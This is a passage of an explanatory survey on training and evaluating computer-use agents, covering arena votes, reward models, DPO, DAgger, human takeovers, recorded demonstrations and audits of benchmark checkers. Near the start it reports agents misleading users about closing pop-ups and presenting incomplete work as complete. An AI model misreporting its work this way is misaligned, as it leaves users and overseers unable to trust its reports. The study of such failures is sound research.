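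There are signs of this problem, but no direct test. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in BrowserArena although it was the only one of the five models that could not see screenshots. In separate tests, it consistently misled users about closing pop-up banners that it could not detect. With so few votes, its lead may be due to chance, and Anupam and colleagues did not check whether false claims won votes. In Computer Agent Arena, agents whose written reasoning contained words such as "retry" and "mistake" won more often, but they were also correct more often, so voters may have rewarded the better work. Showing voters the same pairs with and without the agents' text would test whether the text itself affects their choices.

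Arena, a company known for ranking chatbots by pairwise votes, has dropped them for its agent leaderboard. It assigns models to users' sessions at random and compares how the sessions go. At launch, the signals included whether users approved of the result, whether they complained and whether the agent carried out their corrections. Each user sees only one run, which solves the problem of viewing time, but false claims can still distort the feedback. Arena's own analysis found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who believes the claim may well press "approve". Most of these agents write code and documents instead of operating a screen, but the same problem would arise with computer use.

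### Training on preferences

Developers can train on preferences in two ways. The older way starts with a reward model, a neural network that gives each run a score. Developers fit the scores so that the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of strengths, predicts which run people chose. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to earn high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this method in 2017, when they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions. The newer way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023 and needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the agent itself, using as the score

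score = c × log(probability under the new agent ÷ probability under the original agent)

where c controls how far the new agent may drift from the original. Training raises the score of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one, so the agent becomes more likely to do the first and less likely to do the second.

Both methods need many comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface meant to speed up their collection by letting people compare groups of clips. It displays a robot's recent movements as a circular map, with similar movements next to each other. The user clicks on two clusters, watches the clips in each, moves any that do not belong, and says which group is better. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons and coloured lines mark past ones. The program turns each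 answer into as many preferences as there are clips in the larger group.

Ten people who work with reinforcement learning had to teach the one-legged robot to move to the right. Each spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs, and half used this interface first.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences per person | 204 | 381 |
| Preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
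| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Comparing groups yielded 86.7% more preferences, partly because one answer about two groups counts as several preferences. The average reward was 61% higher with groups, but Kompatscher and colleagues say their sample was too small to claim statistical significance. A separate, statistically significant gain of 69.3% came from simulated raters. Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use.

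Kompatscher and colleagues tested only simulated robots, using one-second clips. A person can take in eight such clips almost at a glance, but not eight recordings of an agent filing an expenses claim. The map also depends on measuring how similar two movements are, which is easier with a robot's joint angles than with screenshots. The method might work better for short extracts from agents' recordings, such as ten attempts to close the same pop-up.

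### Who supplies the preferences for computer-use agents

Published work on training computer-use agents with preferences has often avoided asking people to compare runs. Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o instead in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*. They took screens from an existing dataset and had a small agent, UI-TARS-2B, propose ten next actions for each. GPT-4o was given the dataset's correct answer and scored the proposals from 0 to 100.

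They used these scores to make two sets of pairs. In the first, they ranked the correct answer above any proposal that scored below 80, and in the second, they ranked higher-scoring proposals above lower-scoring ones. GPT-4o gave most proposals a zero, so its scores added little to the first set beyond the information already in the dataset's answers.

After training on both sets, the agent completed 9.33% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps, up from 6.91%, a gain of about nine tasks out of 369. With a 50-step limit, its success rate fell slightly, from 8.83% to 8.24%. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors build up over longer runs, and they also had hardware failures during those tests. The training used comparisons between single actions, so it did not directly teach the agent to finish long tasks.

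Other pairs come from existing recordings or corrections. *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent* (2026) describes pairs that contrast an expert's action on a phone screen with irrelevant things the expert could have tapped. In *UI-TARS* (2025), the paper on ByteDance's agent, the preferred action is a correction and the rejected one is the agent's original mistake on the same screen. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes these as pairs of successful and failed runs, which would be a different kind of training. If a person makes the correction, the pair contains a human judgement, but that person has replaced one action rather than compared two runs.

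None of these projects trained an agent on people's votes between whole runs, though companies may have done so without publishing it. The Computer Agent Arena team has released its 2,201 votes for others to use. That is more than the 900 comparisons behind the backflip, but each vote covers two runs of up to 50 steps and doesn't record which step decided it. A model trained on the votes would have to infer the decisive steps from so few examples. If voters tended to favour runs that ended with a confident message, the model would learn that preference too.

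## Corrections, takeovers and demonstrations

A low rating on the last step of the cereal run shows that the agent should not have stopped at the cart, but not what it should have done instead. An agent trained on the rating alone might therefore learn to refresh the page or search for the cereal again. A person can also supply the right action by replacing one step, part of the run or all of it.

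| Feedback | What the person does | In the cereal run |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Replaces something the agent did or proposed to do | Changes "task finished" to "proceed to checkout" |
| Takeover | Operates the computer in the agent's place for part of the run | Pauses the agent at the cart, goes through the checkout and hands back control |
| Demonstration | Does the whole task while a program records it | Finds the cereal, compares prices and pays |

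Giving this kind of feedback takes more expertise than giving a rating. Almost anyone can see that an order is missing, but only someone who knows a piece of accounting software can correct an agent that is using it. A person's actions also show only one way to do the task. An agent that uses a shop's "Buy now" button has done nothing wrong, even if the person in the demonstration went through the cart.

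### Compounding errors and DAgger

The simplest way to train on demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the person's next action from the instruction, the screen and the steps so far. But recordings of skilled people mostly show tasks going well. If the agent puts the wrong box in the cart, it reaches a screen that may not appear in any demonstration. Without an example to follow, it is likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the screens in its training data.

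Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, explain that in the worst case an imitator's errors grow with the square of the length of the run. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, and does everything wrong once it leaves, it will make on average about 2 wrong steps in a 20-step run and about 7 in a 40-step run. If it could recover immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the length would only double the errors.

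DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method from 2011 that teaches the agent to recover. It works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts some tasks, with an expert taking some of the turns.
2. At every state the run reaches, the expert records what they would do there, even if the agent did something else.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the agent.
4. The next round begins, with the expert taking fewer turns.

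In symbols, the policy that acts in round i is

μᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)πᵢ

where π* is the expert, πᵢ is the current agent and βᵢ is the probability that the expert takes a given turn, which falls towards zero. If s is a state the run reached and a* is the expert's action there, the dataset grows by the rule Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {(s, a*)}. The agent therefore learns from the situations it actually gets into. According to Li and colleagues, this reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the length of the run.

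In the cereal run, s is the instruction, the steps so far and the cart page, and a* is "proceed to checkout". The retrained agent may reach the address form and make a new mistake there, which the expert corrects in the next round. The example has to include the instruction because stopping would have been right if the user had asked the agent only to fill the cart. An agent that learned to check out from every cart would spend people's money without permission.

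Li and colleagues tested DAgger on coding agents, with a larger AI model as the expert. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, their two trained agents fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the bugs. The best of the other training methods they tried scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points lower. The DAgger agents also did better than agents trained only to imitate the larger model's successful runs.

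Labelling every step is practical for a model but not for a person. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent starts the run and the expert finishes it, which is closer to a takeover. It also beat plain imitation but did worse than the full method. The study supports the principle of labelling the agent's own states, but it did not compare human experts with the model, so it doesn't show how much human labelling would be worthwhile.

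### Pausing the agent and taking over

With a takeover, people need to act only where they think the agent needs help. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that supports this. Before each action, the agent highlights the button or field it intends to use and explains why. The user has at most five seconds to object, after which the extension carries out the action. A user who objects can pause the agent, do a few steps by hand and press "resume".

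During the pause, the extension records which pages and buttons the user uses. A language model removes irrelevant events and rewrites the rest in the agent's action format. The agent sees these actions when it resumes, so it does not repeat them. In one run, the agent could not find a forum about space. The user opened the forum, and the agent found the right post and went to its comments.

Three of the paper's authors tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks:

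| Who did the tasks | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, the person did 15% of the steps and the pair succeeded about twice as often as the agent alone. The pair beat a person working alone by six percentage points, but this lead is less certain because it amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks. With the weaker model, the pair did worse than the person alone. The step counts also leave out the time the person spent watching the agent. In a later study of the same extension, users gave an average of 4.05 out of 7 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without it.

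Instead of having a person watch, a developer can let the agent ask for help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software, compares these arrangements. In human-initiated takeover, an expert watches and steps in when the agent makes a serious mistake. In agent-initiated assistance, the agent has an extra action for requesting help, and the expert does only what it asks. The paper reports results for tasks in VSCode, a code editor:

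| Agent and tasks | Alone | Expert can take over | Agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Asking for help made little difference because the agents rarely asked. They made no requests on the basic tasks and 0.2 to 0.3 per task on the harder ones, where experts who could take over stepped in about three or four times per task. The percentages are consistent with there being 15 harder tasks, so Qwen's rise from 6.7% to 13.3% would be one extra task. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when they need help.

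A takeover can take an expert nearly as long as doing the whole task. On the harder tasks, the expert spent an average of 62 seconds operating the computer for Qwen. People needed an average of 83 seconds to do a whole task of this level across all the software in the benchmark. VSCode tasks may take longer than average, but the 62 seconds include only the time at the controls. The success rates in the takeover column measure the expert and the agent together, so a developer should not give those runs the same outcome label as runs the agent completed alone.

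### Going back to an earlier step

People often notice a mistake only after the agent has built on it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface for coding agents that shows a run as a chain of actions, with failures in red. The user can comment on a step, correct the final result, or fork the run by choosing an earlier action and continuing from there with new instructions. The display keeps the old branch beside the new one.

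One user asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose the app's colours and style without asking. To keep the earlier discussion of features, the user forked the run just before the agent began building and told it to agree on the design first. The agent then asked about the design before it wrote any code. VibeTrace then compared the two branches and saved a written rule about settling the design before building. The agent applied the rule in the user's next project.

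A fork gives developers unusually useful data because the branches start from the same state and differ in what the person changed. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can also behave differently by chance when it repeats a step.

Yan and colleagues tested whether such rules help on later tasks. They collected rules from 30 software bugs and gave them to the agent for 20 others, which it attempted five times each. Its success rate rose from 65% to 68% and its cost fell by 15.5%. Rules drawn from the runs without feedback left the success rate at 65%. But the feedback came from a program, which forked each run that failed the benchmark's checker and added the same general advice to look for the root cause and make a minimal fix. A person who had read the run could have been much more specific, so the test doesn't show how much human feedback would add.

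Forking is also harder for computer use than for code. A developer can restore files from a copy, but cannot unsend an email or reliably cancel an order. In testing, saving the state of a virtual machine at each step would solve most of this problem. On a live shopping site, the user may have to correct the agent before it acts.

### When and why people step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, used CowPilot to collect CowCorpus, a dataset of web tasks that people and agents worked on together. Twenty people each did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, which produced 400 trajectories. They report 2,748 agent actions and 1,476 human actions, but their averages per task imply only about 500 human actions, and they do not explain the difference.

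Participants gave several reasons for stepping in. Some corrected a wrong click or freed an agent that was repeating itself. Others took over before the agent reached a difficult menu or a CAPTCHA. Some changed the task as they watched. For example, a user might ask for toothpaste and realize they want a particular brand only when the agent picks a different one. The agent's choice is reasonable given the instruction, so a developer who treats every intervention as proof of an error would mislabel it.

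Guo and colleagues measured how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the run they did so and whether they gave control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Group | How often they step in | When | Do they give control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Usually not; they finish the task themselves |
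| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Usually |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and the algorithm had only 20 people to sort, so other studies may well find a different number. The differences between people still matter for training, because a correction from a collaborative user shows how the agent continues afterwards, while a run from the takeover group ends with human work that resembles part of a demonstration.

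The team then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. They report that accuracy improved by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, from 23.9% to 85.3% for one model and from 18.3% to 81.7% for the other. But people intervened on only about one step in seven, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would also score 85.3%. The better model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and predicted 8 that didn't happen. Before training, it had predicted an intervention at almost every step, so much of the gain came from learning that interventions are rare.

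Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asks for input only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Its user ratings were on average 36.8% better than the original CowPilot's. This figure combines six questions, including ones about effort, control and speed, so it measures more than usefulness. Only four of the sixteen people who rated the new agent had used the old one, and the researchers did not assign people to the versions at random. The result is encouraging for agents that ask at better moments, but it does not establish how large the benefit is.

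### What silence means

In a CowPilot log, a step that the user approved of looks the same as a step that ran because five seconds passed. When a wrong step runs, the user may have been reading another page, may have seen the mistake and expected the agent to fix it, or may have been unable to tell that the step was wrong. In the Magentic-UI study described earlier, most participants did not notice that the agent had estimated a ticket price.

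Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in every 100 steps and its user catches half of them. If a developer labels the 95 uninterrupted steps as correct, only 5 of those labels will be wrong, but they are likely to cover the errors that are hardest to see. Training on them would teach the agent to make mistakes that people overlook. If the user isn't watching at all, every error gets a positive label, including the decision to stop at the cart.

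Guo and colleagues left the hands-off group out of their training and test data because its members never intervened, so there was nothing to predict. That avoids treating the group's silence as approval, but it also left the models with no data on when those users would want to be asked.

A safer approach is to record silence as a missing label. The interface could log whether the agent's tab was visible and whether the user had scrolled or moved the mouse, which would at least identify steps that nobody saw. CowPilot can also ask users whether a step was right. A developer could ask this about a small random sample of uninterrupted steps to estimate how often such steps are wrong without constantly interrupting users.

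### Recording demonstrations

Demonstrations, unlike corrections and takeovers, do not need an agent that is already good enough to attempt the task, and developers have collected them in large numbers. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes AgentNet Tool, which runs in the background on an annotator's own computer. It records a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard event, and the accessibility tree (the text outline that screen readers use).

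One task can produce thousands of events, most of them tiny mouse movements. The program reduces them to actions an agent could take. It joins key presses into a line of text, merges small scrolls into one and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement.

The program then has to match each action with a screenshot. It goes back to before the mouse began to move and takes the last frame that looks different. Just before the click, the cursor is already over "Add to cart", so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the cursor is.

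The annotator reviews and edits the recording, describes the task and submits it. Reviewers then reject it or grade it as ok, good or excellent, based on how clear, varied and complex the task is. The published dataset has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

Earlier projects asked people for perfect demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues keep recordings that contain mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screens before and after each step and marks the steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The agent does not learn to imitate those steps, but it can learn from how the person recovered. These recoveries cover some situations that flawless demonstrations miss, although people's mistakes may differ from an agent's.

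A model trained only on the recorded screens and actions completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. The team then had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to each action, and used it in training along with several other improvements. Their best model reached 45.0% on the verified version of the benchmark, a strong result for an open model in 2025. However, the added reasoning is a model's guess, since a recording can show someone clicking on a cereal but not that they chose it because their child likes the cartoon.

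### Using a recording as guidance

Projects from 2026 also give agents recordings as instructions, without further training. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns one recording into a written skill. An AI agent reads the log of actions, looks at screenshots and replays parts of the video when something is unclear. It then writes the procedure, including the order of steps that depend on each other and how to check that the task is complete. It replaces details such as a date or a name with general descriptions. For example, a skill made from a demonstration of buying cereal might include the rule that the task is complete only when the shop displays an order number.

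The researchers recorded 350 successful demonstrations, totalling about 8.5 hours, and tested the skills with four models. On 64 office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 fully completed 23.4% without a skill and 48.4% with one. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 42.2% to 50.0%. In these tests, each skill came from a demonstration of the same task the agent had to do, which favours the skills.

A harder test changed the details of each task, such as a flight's destination and date. GPT-5.5 improved from 37.5% to 46.9% and Opus 4.8 from 45.3% to 54.7%, with each completing six more tasks. The skills therefore carry over to new tasks in the same application, but the study did not test them in applications without demonstrations. Existing products based on the same idea include OpenAI's Record & Replay and Claude's "Record a skill" feature.

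*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes an agent trained to follow recordings flexibly. A model divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal and a visible sign that it is complete. The agent sees the whole checklist of subtasks but only the current subtask's steps. These steps contain no screen coordinates, so the agent has to find each button on the live screen. It marks each subtask as complete before moving on. Some training examples include recordings that partly contradict the screen or are unrelated to the task, so that the agent learns when to ignore them.

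On 33 long office tasks, giving the agent one recording of the task raised its success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. Stronger AI agents made those recordings, and people completed and tidied them. The team also has 45 recordings of people doing related but different tasks. These are closer to what a user would provide, but the team has not yet tested them systematically. On ten game-development tasks, where the agent received human recordings along with online tutorials, its average score rose only from 76.8 to 81.2. The evidence for using human demonstrations as guidance is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

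### Changing the model or writing a rule

A developer can use a correction to change the model's weights or store it as text for the agent to read. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ColorBrowserAgent*, argue for storing it. Training on runs from particular websites is expensive, they say, and the developer may have to repeat it when a site changes.

In one system, a program looks for signs that the agent has failed. An expert then examines the failure and writes a tip about how the site works, rather than how to do that one task. The experts wrote 52 tips for five kinds of site in less than a day. When the agent visits a site, the system finds the relevant tips by the page's address, keywords or appearance.

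The most informative test used WebChoreArena, a set of longer tasks. The experts had written the rules while watching failures on an older benchmark, WebArena, and did not change them for the new tasks. The rules raised the agent's success rate from 34.4% to 47.4%. The rate rose from 33.9% to 53.5% on GitLab, a site for managing code, but only from 38.5% to 43.6% on the shopping site. The overall gain is large for a day's work, but the tasks involved the same kinds of site that the experts had studied, so the result does not show that the rules would help on other kinds.

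For the cereal run, the rule might be "An item in the cart is not yet an order; look for the confirmation page". It would take effect on the next run, and anyone could read, edit or delete it. But the agent has to retrieve the rule and follow it, and a rule about one shop's checkout becomes wrong when the shop redesigns the page. Written advice is also little help to an agent that knows which button to press but keeps missing it. Changing the weights suits skills the agent needs everywhere, such as accurate clicking, and may teach it to finish purchases on shops that no rule covers.

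Developers can combine these methods. UI-Mate first trains its model on recorded runs, then uses reinforcement learning, and still gives the model recordings as guidance. A developer could also store a correction as a rule straight away and add it to the training data once similar corrections have accumulated.

### Consent and privacy

A recording of someone's screen can contain passwords, private messages and bank balances, whereas a rating reveals little about the person who gives it. The recording may also include information about people who never agreed to take part, such as a friend whose message appears in a notification.

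AgentNet's annotators worked on their own computers, which made the recordings more realistic but also increased the privacy risk. All signed consent forms, and Wang and colleagues used several layers of privacy protection. The annotators could also review and edit a recording before submitting it. Claude then examined the screenshots, so consent to a project like this needs to cover processing by an outside AI model as well as by the research team.

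In CowCorpus, participants saw a summary after each task and decided whether to download and share the log. This gives people control over what they share, but they may withhold embarrassing or personal runs, which would make the dataset less representative. *Work2Skill*'s demonstrators avoided most of this problem by working in the benchmarks' test environments, where the accounts and files were not their own. However, such recordings can't show how people organise their own work.

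Leaving out the most sensitive data may also make a recording less useful. *Work2Skill* found that removing the keystroke logs and the marks added to the screenshots lowered GPT-5.5's success rate by 21.9 percentage points, more than removing the screenshots did. This was one test on 64 tasks, but it suggests developers will have a reason to keep the logs. They could mask password fields before saving anything, and delete the raw recording once they have turned it into a written skill and checked the skill for names and account details.

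Consent is also harder to rely on when an employer does the recording, because staff may not feel free to refuse. Withdrawing consent after training is difficult because, although a developer can easily delete a recording or a stored rule, removing its influence from a model's weights may require retraining the model.

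## Rule-based reward compared with human judgement

Ratings, votes and corrections all need a person to look at each run. With a rule-based checker, someone decides before any agent starts what the shop's database should look like when the task is finished, and writes a program that tests for it. The program can then check any number of runs. Its results still depend on human judgement, but that judgement was made without seeing the runs.

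### A checker for the cereal task

A checker for the cereal task could work like this:

```
ACCEPTED = {"Cocoa Puffs, 10.4 oz"}

function check_cereal(agent):
    shop.restore("clean copy")
    before = shop.query("all orders by this shopper")

    agent.run("Buy the cheapest cereal with a
               cartoon character on the box")

    after = shop.query("all orders by this shopper")
    new_orders = after - before

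    if new_orders contains exactly one order
       and that order contains exactly one item
       and the item is in ACCEPTED:
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

Restoring a clean copy gives every agent the same starting point. Subtracting the old orders from the new list leaves only what this agent bought. For the original cereal run, nothing is left, so the checker returns "fail".

The first line is the hardest part because the program cannot detect which boxes have cartoon characters. Whoever writes it has to look at the boxes, compare the prices and write down the answer. If two boxes tie for the lowest price and only one is listed, the program will reject a correct purchase of the other.

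Checkers can also inspect the agent's answer or the address of the last page it visited. On the cereal run, these checks could give different verdicts:

| Type of check | What it might require | Verdict on the cereal run |
|---|---|---|
| State | A new order for the right cereal | Fail |
| Answer text | The words "Cocoa Puffs" in the closing message | Pass |
| Final address | The browser is on the order confirmation page | Fail |

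The answer check wrongly gives a pass because the agent's message correctly named the cereal it had found. This check suits tasks where the user only wants an answer. The address check correctly fails the agent, but it would also fail one that placed the order and then went back to the home page.

Some benchmarks mix rule-based checks with AI judges. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a web agent, describes an evaluation on WebArena that could require a particular final URL, a particular element on the final page, or approval of the answer by a majority of five GPT-4.1 judges. So a score on a benchmark with rule-based checks may depend partly on a model's judgement.

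### Why developers use checkers

A checker that reads a fixed state gives the same verdict every time, but an AI judge may not. In *Veritas*, a study of how to generate and test checkers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, identical answers twice. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks, even with randomness set to zero.

Checkers also take almost no human time to run. If a checker takes five hours to write and test, and a person needs ten minutes to review a run, the checker saves time after 30 runs. Training an agent may require thousands of runs.

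A state check also ignores what the agent says about its own work, whereas a checker that reads the conversation can pass a failed run. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples comes from τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. The agent had to verify a bank customer's identity and record that it had done so. The researchers removed the recording step from a successful run but left the conversation unchanged. A checker that required a new database record correctly failed the altered run. Another passed it because it also accepted a conversation in which the customer gave a date of birth.

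The state can also contain evidence that no screenshot shows. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists changed files, application settings and background processes as examples, and notes that even people struggle to judge such tasks from the screen alone. For instance, a screenshot of an edited spreadsheet may not show whether the agent saved it, but a checker can open the file to find out.

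### Agreement with experts

AgentRewardBench compared the benchmarks' own checkers directly with expert labels and found that the checkers had high precision (83.8%) but low recall (55.9%). The table converts the results for each benchmark into numbers of runs.

| Benchmark | Runs | Successes according to experts | Successes the checker passed | Failures the checker passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
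| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 46 | 8 |
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 64 | 17 |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 34 | 0 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 1,106 | 295 | 165 | 32 |

The rule-based checkers rejected 130 of the 295 successes and passed 32 failures, so their most common mistake was to reject good work. In one WebArena task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The checker failed it because the reply had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly.

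The checkers' agreement with the experts varied widely between benchmarks. WorkArena's checkers, which inspect records in ServiceNow, agreed with the experts on 61 of 64 runs. But the checkers for WorkArena++, which has longer tasks on the same platform, had a recall of only 38.5%. Checking the state therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker is reliable. Recall may be lower on longer tasks because they have more valid routes and results that the checker's author did not foresee, though Lù and colleagues did not test this explanation.

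If checkers missed the same share of every agent's successes, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right. On WebArena, the errors were uneven:

| Agent | Success according to experts | Success according to checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The experts judged that GPT-4o completed seven more of the 78 tasks than Qwen2.5-VL, but the rule-based checks counted three fewer. The ranking of the two agents also reversed on WorkArena++. The agents' phrasing may be one reason, because an exact-match check favours an agent that answers with only a name over one that answers in a sentence, even if both found the right answer.

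The expert labels also contain some mistakes, as Rosset and colleagues' stricter review showed. If some of the "missed successes" were really failures, the checkers' true recall is higher than 55.9%. But labelling errors cannot explain cases like the Acadia answer, where the agent was clearly right.

### Audits of runs scored as failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's.

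| Benchmark | Runs audited | Valid work the checker rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

In total, 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In a broken task, the agent had no fair chance of succeeding. For example, one OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another.

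The error rate of 10.7% and the recall of 55.9% are compatible because they have different denominators. In AgentRewardBench, the checkers marked 909 runs as failures, and the experts judged 130 of those (14.3%) successful. Most "fail" verdicts were right because most runs had failed. The two studies are not independent, since 93 of the 150 audited runs came from AgentRewardBench.

The estimate also depends on who judges. On the 104 runs that all four raters reviewed, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The kappa between the two human groups was 0.59, on a set chosen to include the hardest cases. GPT-5.5 found 14 cases of wrongly rejected work with screenshots but only 8 without them.

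Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit did not measure false passes. Suppose a benchmark reports that an agent succeeded on 40% of tasks. If checkers wrongly rejected 10.7% of the remaining runs, counting those runs as successes would raise the rate to 46.4%. But some of the 40% may be false passes, so the true rate could be above or below the reported one.

An audit with a newer agent found the same problem. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks, varying the step limit and whether the agent had a written guide to the websites. People then reviewed the runs that the checkers had marked as failures.

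| Set-up | Tasks the checkers passed | Successes after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| 15 steps with guide | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps with guide | 51 | 63 |

The review added 9 to 14 successes to each set-up, or 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. By the checkers' scores, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when it had a higher step limit, but after the review the difference was only one task. A developer who trusted the original scores might have investigated why extra steps made the agent worse, when most of the difference came from the checkers.

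The reviewers relied on evidence in a fixed order, starting with the state of the website, then screenshots and the results of actions, then the agent's final answer, and finally its notes about its own progress. They did not change a failure to a success if only the agent's notes supported the change. Like Dong and colleagues, they did not look for false passes, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

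### How people repaired OSWorld's checkers

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a large repair of this kind. The lab had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, groups using the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, reported about 300 problems. About ten people then spent roughly two months checking and fixing them. If they all worked full time, each problem took an average of more than one person-day.

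Many of the problems arose from valid solutions that the checkers' designers had not considered. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An empty line separated them, and an agent could reasonably change that line's spacing or leave it alone. In another task, the agent was supposed to report that VS Code could not show a custom background, but agents found an extension that made it possible.

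Other tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. For example, speedtest.net had removed a button for exporting results that one task depended on. Some instructions were also too vague, such as a request for a purple background that did not specify a shade.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones. It added more accepted solutions, allowed a range of colours and told the checkers to ignore differences such as dollar signs in spreadsheet cells. It also marked tasks that depend on changeable websites. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

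Some errors remained after the repair. Epoch AI later had one researcher inspect every task and another review a sample. They found that about 10% of tasks had serious errors and about 10% relied on live web data. In one task, the user asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pickup and return at noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out of a spreadsheet because its cells are too big. The checker accepts any reduction, so an agent would pass even if it made the cells too small to read.

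The zoom task shows why not every strict checker should be loosened. Repairing checkers also makes progress harder to measure, because a newer agent may score higher on a repaired benchmark without being any better.

WebArena has had a similar repair. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks that reduced false negatives by about 11% for the agent tested. The new checkers account for data type, so they can treat two ways of writing the same value as equal. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, explains that the instructions now specify the answer format too. An agent told to return only the park's name has less reason to reply with a sentence, and the checker no longer needs a model to interpret the reply.

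But for some tasks, the new checkers assume that the agent will submit a form in the browser, and they look for the request this sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can create the requested forum post through the website's programming interface instead. This does not send the browser request, so the checker would not count the post as a success. Baya's developers went back to checking the resulting page. That is fair if the test is about getting the post written, but a test of how well an agent operates a browser might reasonably reject the shortcut.

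### Bad runs that pass

Finding checkers that are too lenient requires testing them on incorrect runs. Zhang and colleagues built test runs whose correct verdicts they knew in advance. They started from a reference solution and removed a step or changed a value to create near-misses that should fail. They also made harmless changes that should not affect the verdict, and included a run in which the agent did nothing.

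Here is how the same method would test the cereal checker:

| Test run | Correct verdict | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the right cereal | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Fills the cart but does not order | Fail | Fail |
| Orders a more expensive cereal | Fail | Fail |
| Looks at other cereals, then orders the right one | Pass | Pass |
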